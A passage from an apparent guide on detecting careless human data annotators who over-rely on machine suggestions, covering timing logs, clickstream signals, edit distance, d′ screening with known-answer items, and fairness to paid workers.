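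Above the floor, time is a poor guide to quality. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers answered questions about videos, and the time they spent correlated at 0.23 with the share of true labels they found and at 0.04 with the share of their labels that were correct. Participants in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment spent about the same time on right and wrong suggestions (averages of 55 and 54 seconds), whereas Levy's clinicians slowed down when a suggested label was wrong.

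Slower work can accompany more disagreement between annotators. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers on a screen that blurred all the text except where the mouse pointed. Pairs of workers who disagreed read more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 versus 315 milliseconds per word), though both read about the same share of the words. Hard items probably caused both the slow reading and the disagreement, so a supervisor who rewarded slowness would partly be rewarding people for being assigned difficult items.

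Comparing each annotator's pace with their own unaided pace avoids penalising people who are naturally quick. In the earlier timing example, correcting suggestions took about half as long as labelling from scratch. If an annotator's average time fell below the 15 seconds needed just to check a suggestion (38% of her unaided time), she would probably be skipping the check on some items.

The limit has to allow for legitimate gains in speed. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, 72% of annotators were faster with suggestions, and the median gain was 35%. A rule that flagged everyone who worked a third faster than their unaided pace would therefore flag many ordinary annotators. The unaided pace also needs regular updating because speed can change a great deal with practice, although *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowdworkers' accuracy changed very little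 over their time on a job.

### Checking log signals against known errors

Researchers have long tried to detect poor work from behaviour. For example, in *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms*, Matsui, Ferrara and colleagues (2020) used sequences of clicks to find underperformers, including people who copied other users' forecasts. Checking whether such signals detect anchoring requires knowing which machine outputs were wrong.

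In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 participants. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, the researchers scored over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. They then grouped similar stretches of behaviour, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and looked for groups whose members had high or low scores.

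People with high scores on the trip task pasted text, often whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute and did not edit it. Those with low scores pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. On the article and trip tasks, people with low scores tended to scroll through the instructions or source text before consulting the chatbot.

Some of this link is mechanical, since anyone who pastes a paragraph containing an error copies the error too unless they remove it. The patterns also differed between tasks. Of 154 groups of behaviour, 54 passed the researchers' consistency checks, and 18 of those had clearly high or low scores. A labelling team would need to repeat the exercise on its own interface before using any of these signals.

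Time logs can make people look more thoughtful than they were. In the equipment task, some people with high scores paused for a long time before they consulted the chatbot, then adopted its answer.

The evidence for using runs of identical labels as a signal is weaker. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, without machine suggestions. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, while the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a drift toward labelling on autopilot. But randomly shuffling the finished labels would give an average run of about 1.6, and a batch with somewhat more neutral tweets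 would give longer runs even if everyone was careful. Speed did not predict agreement, and the students sped up mainly between the first two batches, long before agreement dropped.

The strongest predictor of agreement was when the students worked. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within the same minute and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and interpret borderline cases alike. The students could not see each other's labels in the tool, but they might have been sitting together and comparing answers. The timestamps fit either explanation, so near-perfect agreement on a subjective task is a reason to look more closely at how the annotators worked.

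### Monitoring rules that projects have published

Few projects publish the exact rules they use to exclude annotators. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a collection of ratings of how attractive images and videos are, is an exception. Its team flagged people who met any of these conditions:

- More than 20% of their responses took less than 10 seconds for an image or 30 seconds for a video.
- They gave their favourite rating unusually often.
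- Their ratings of the same item differed unusually widely when they saw it again.

For the last two conditions, "unusually" meant more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average. The rules excluded 16 of 145 annotators. The team set the time floors by doing the task themselves, which is sensible and takes little effort. They chose the 20% limit because people above it would have had too few usable ratings left, so it doesn't mark the point where carelessness begins.

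*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) excluded people who gave every explanation the same score and two who never marked anything as incorrect. A similar check for machine suggestions is to look for people who accept or reject all of them, which Beck and colleagues also recommend. When they left out participants who gave the same answer for all ten emissions tables, their main findings on early errors did not change.

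*ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to monitor annotators who revise longer texts. At Google, a model drafted a detailed description of an image, and up to three people then revised it in turn. The paper recommends tracking the edit distance between successive versions while annotators are new to the job. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one version into the next. If the second person has to rewrite most of the first person's text, the first person needs feedback.

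A small edit distance is harder to interpret. As the project went on, successive versions became more alike and revisers spent less time on them. Garg and colleagues interpreted the growing similarity as a sign of agreement and quality, and cut the number of rounds once it reached 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical wording. They may well be right, since the annotators had learned from each other's edits and the model's drafts had improved. But the same trends would appear if revisers had begun to approve whatever they received, and edit distance can't distinguish the two explanations. Garg and colleagues recognise that people may rely too heavily on the draft, and advise spot checks and a comparison with descriptions people write without a draft. Those two checks could help show which explanation is correct.

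### Letting logs choose whom to test

Suppose that 10 of a project's 200 annotators accept machine suggestions without checking them. A rule based on the logs flags eight of them, but also wrongly flags 19 (10%) of the other 190. Dismissing all 27 flagged annotators would remove more than two careful annotators for each careless one.

The list is still useful for deciding where to spend a limited supply of known-answer items. A screening procedure could work like this:

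1. Give everyone a few items without suggestions each week, to keep their unaided pace up to date.
2. Flag annotators who often work below the reading-time floor, fall far below their own unaided pace, or accept clearly more suggestions than the model gets right.
3. Add a random selection of unflagged people, to find out what the rule misses.
4. Mix 40 known-answer items into each selected person's ordinary work, 20 with right suggestions and 20 with planted errors.
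5. Calculate d′ and its margin of error, and compare the result with other people's on the same items.
6. Test again with new items before taking any action that affects someone's job.

Given the checking and fixing times in the earlier example, a careful annotator would spend about 25 minutes on the 40 items. Testing the 27 flagged people would take about 11 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 200.

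Forty items are enough to identify only clear cases. The table shows three possible results, calculated with a standard correction that adds half an acceptance to each count and one item to each total. Without the correction, d′ is undefined for anyone who accepts all or none of either kind of item.

| Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | d′ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
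| 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 1.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.0 | −1.0 to 1.0 |

The test separates the top annotator from the bottom one, but the middle annotator could be nearly as good as the top one or barely better than chance. Earlier experiments found many conscientious people in the middle.

An annotator with a d′ near zero may have misunderstood the guidelines, as many participants in the emissions experiment probably did, so the score doesn't prove carelessness either. If an annotator fails on only one kind of item and her times look normal, she probably needs better instructions.

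### Gaming and fairness to paid workers

Annotators whose income depends on a rule will try to work out what it is. Someone who knows the minimum time can open an item, look away and click once that time has passed. If annotators are paid a flat rate per item, the wait removes much of the financial reward for not reading, but it doesn't improve the labels.

Limiting acceptance rates does harm because the easiest way to comply is to reject some suggestions at random, as annotator B did. If a model is 90% accurate, randomly rejecting 100 of its 1,000 suggestions discards about 90 correct ones and catches about 10 wrong ones. Requiring a minimum number of edits encourages annotators to swap one adequate word for another.

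Random rejections don't raise d′, so it is harder to game unless annotators can recognise the test items, which is more likely when a project reuses them. In *Training object class detectors with click supervision* (2017), workers clicked on the centres of objects in batches of 20 images, two of which had known answers. Workers who did badly on those two couldn't submit the batch, which cut the average click error by more than a quarter. But the same few test images appeared in many batches, so regular workers could have learned to recognise them. A long-running project needs a larger pool and should retire test items as annotators see them.

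Strict rules also exclude careful people. *Beyond Labels* (2026) dropped participants who missed even one known-answer item before it analysed response times. Someone with a 98% chance of getting each such item right has an 18% chance of missing at least one of ten. Such a rule may be acceptable when researchers want clean data for a study, but it is a poor reason to withhold someone's pay. Leaving labels out of a dataset and refusing to pay for them are separate decisions, and a flag from a log does not justify either one.

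Projects should tell annotators what the tool records, pay for test items at the normal rate and let people explain an odd pattern before it counts against them. A slow connection, a screen reader or a phone call can distort a time log. Monitoring may also take time. Several people who tried the blurred screen complained that it slowed their reading, and de Langis and colleagues advise teams that use it to adjust pay.
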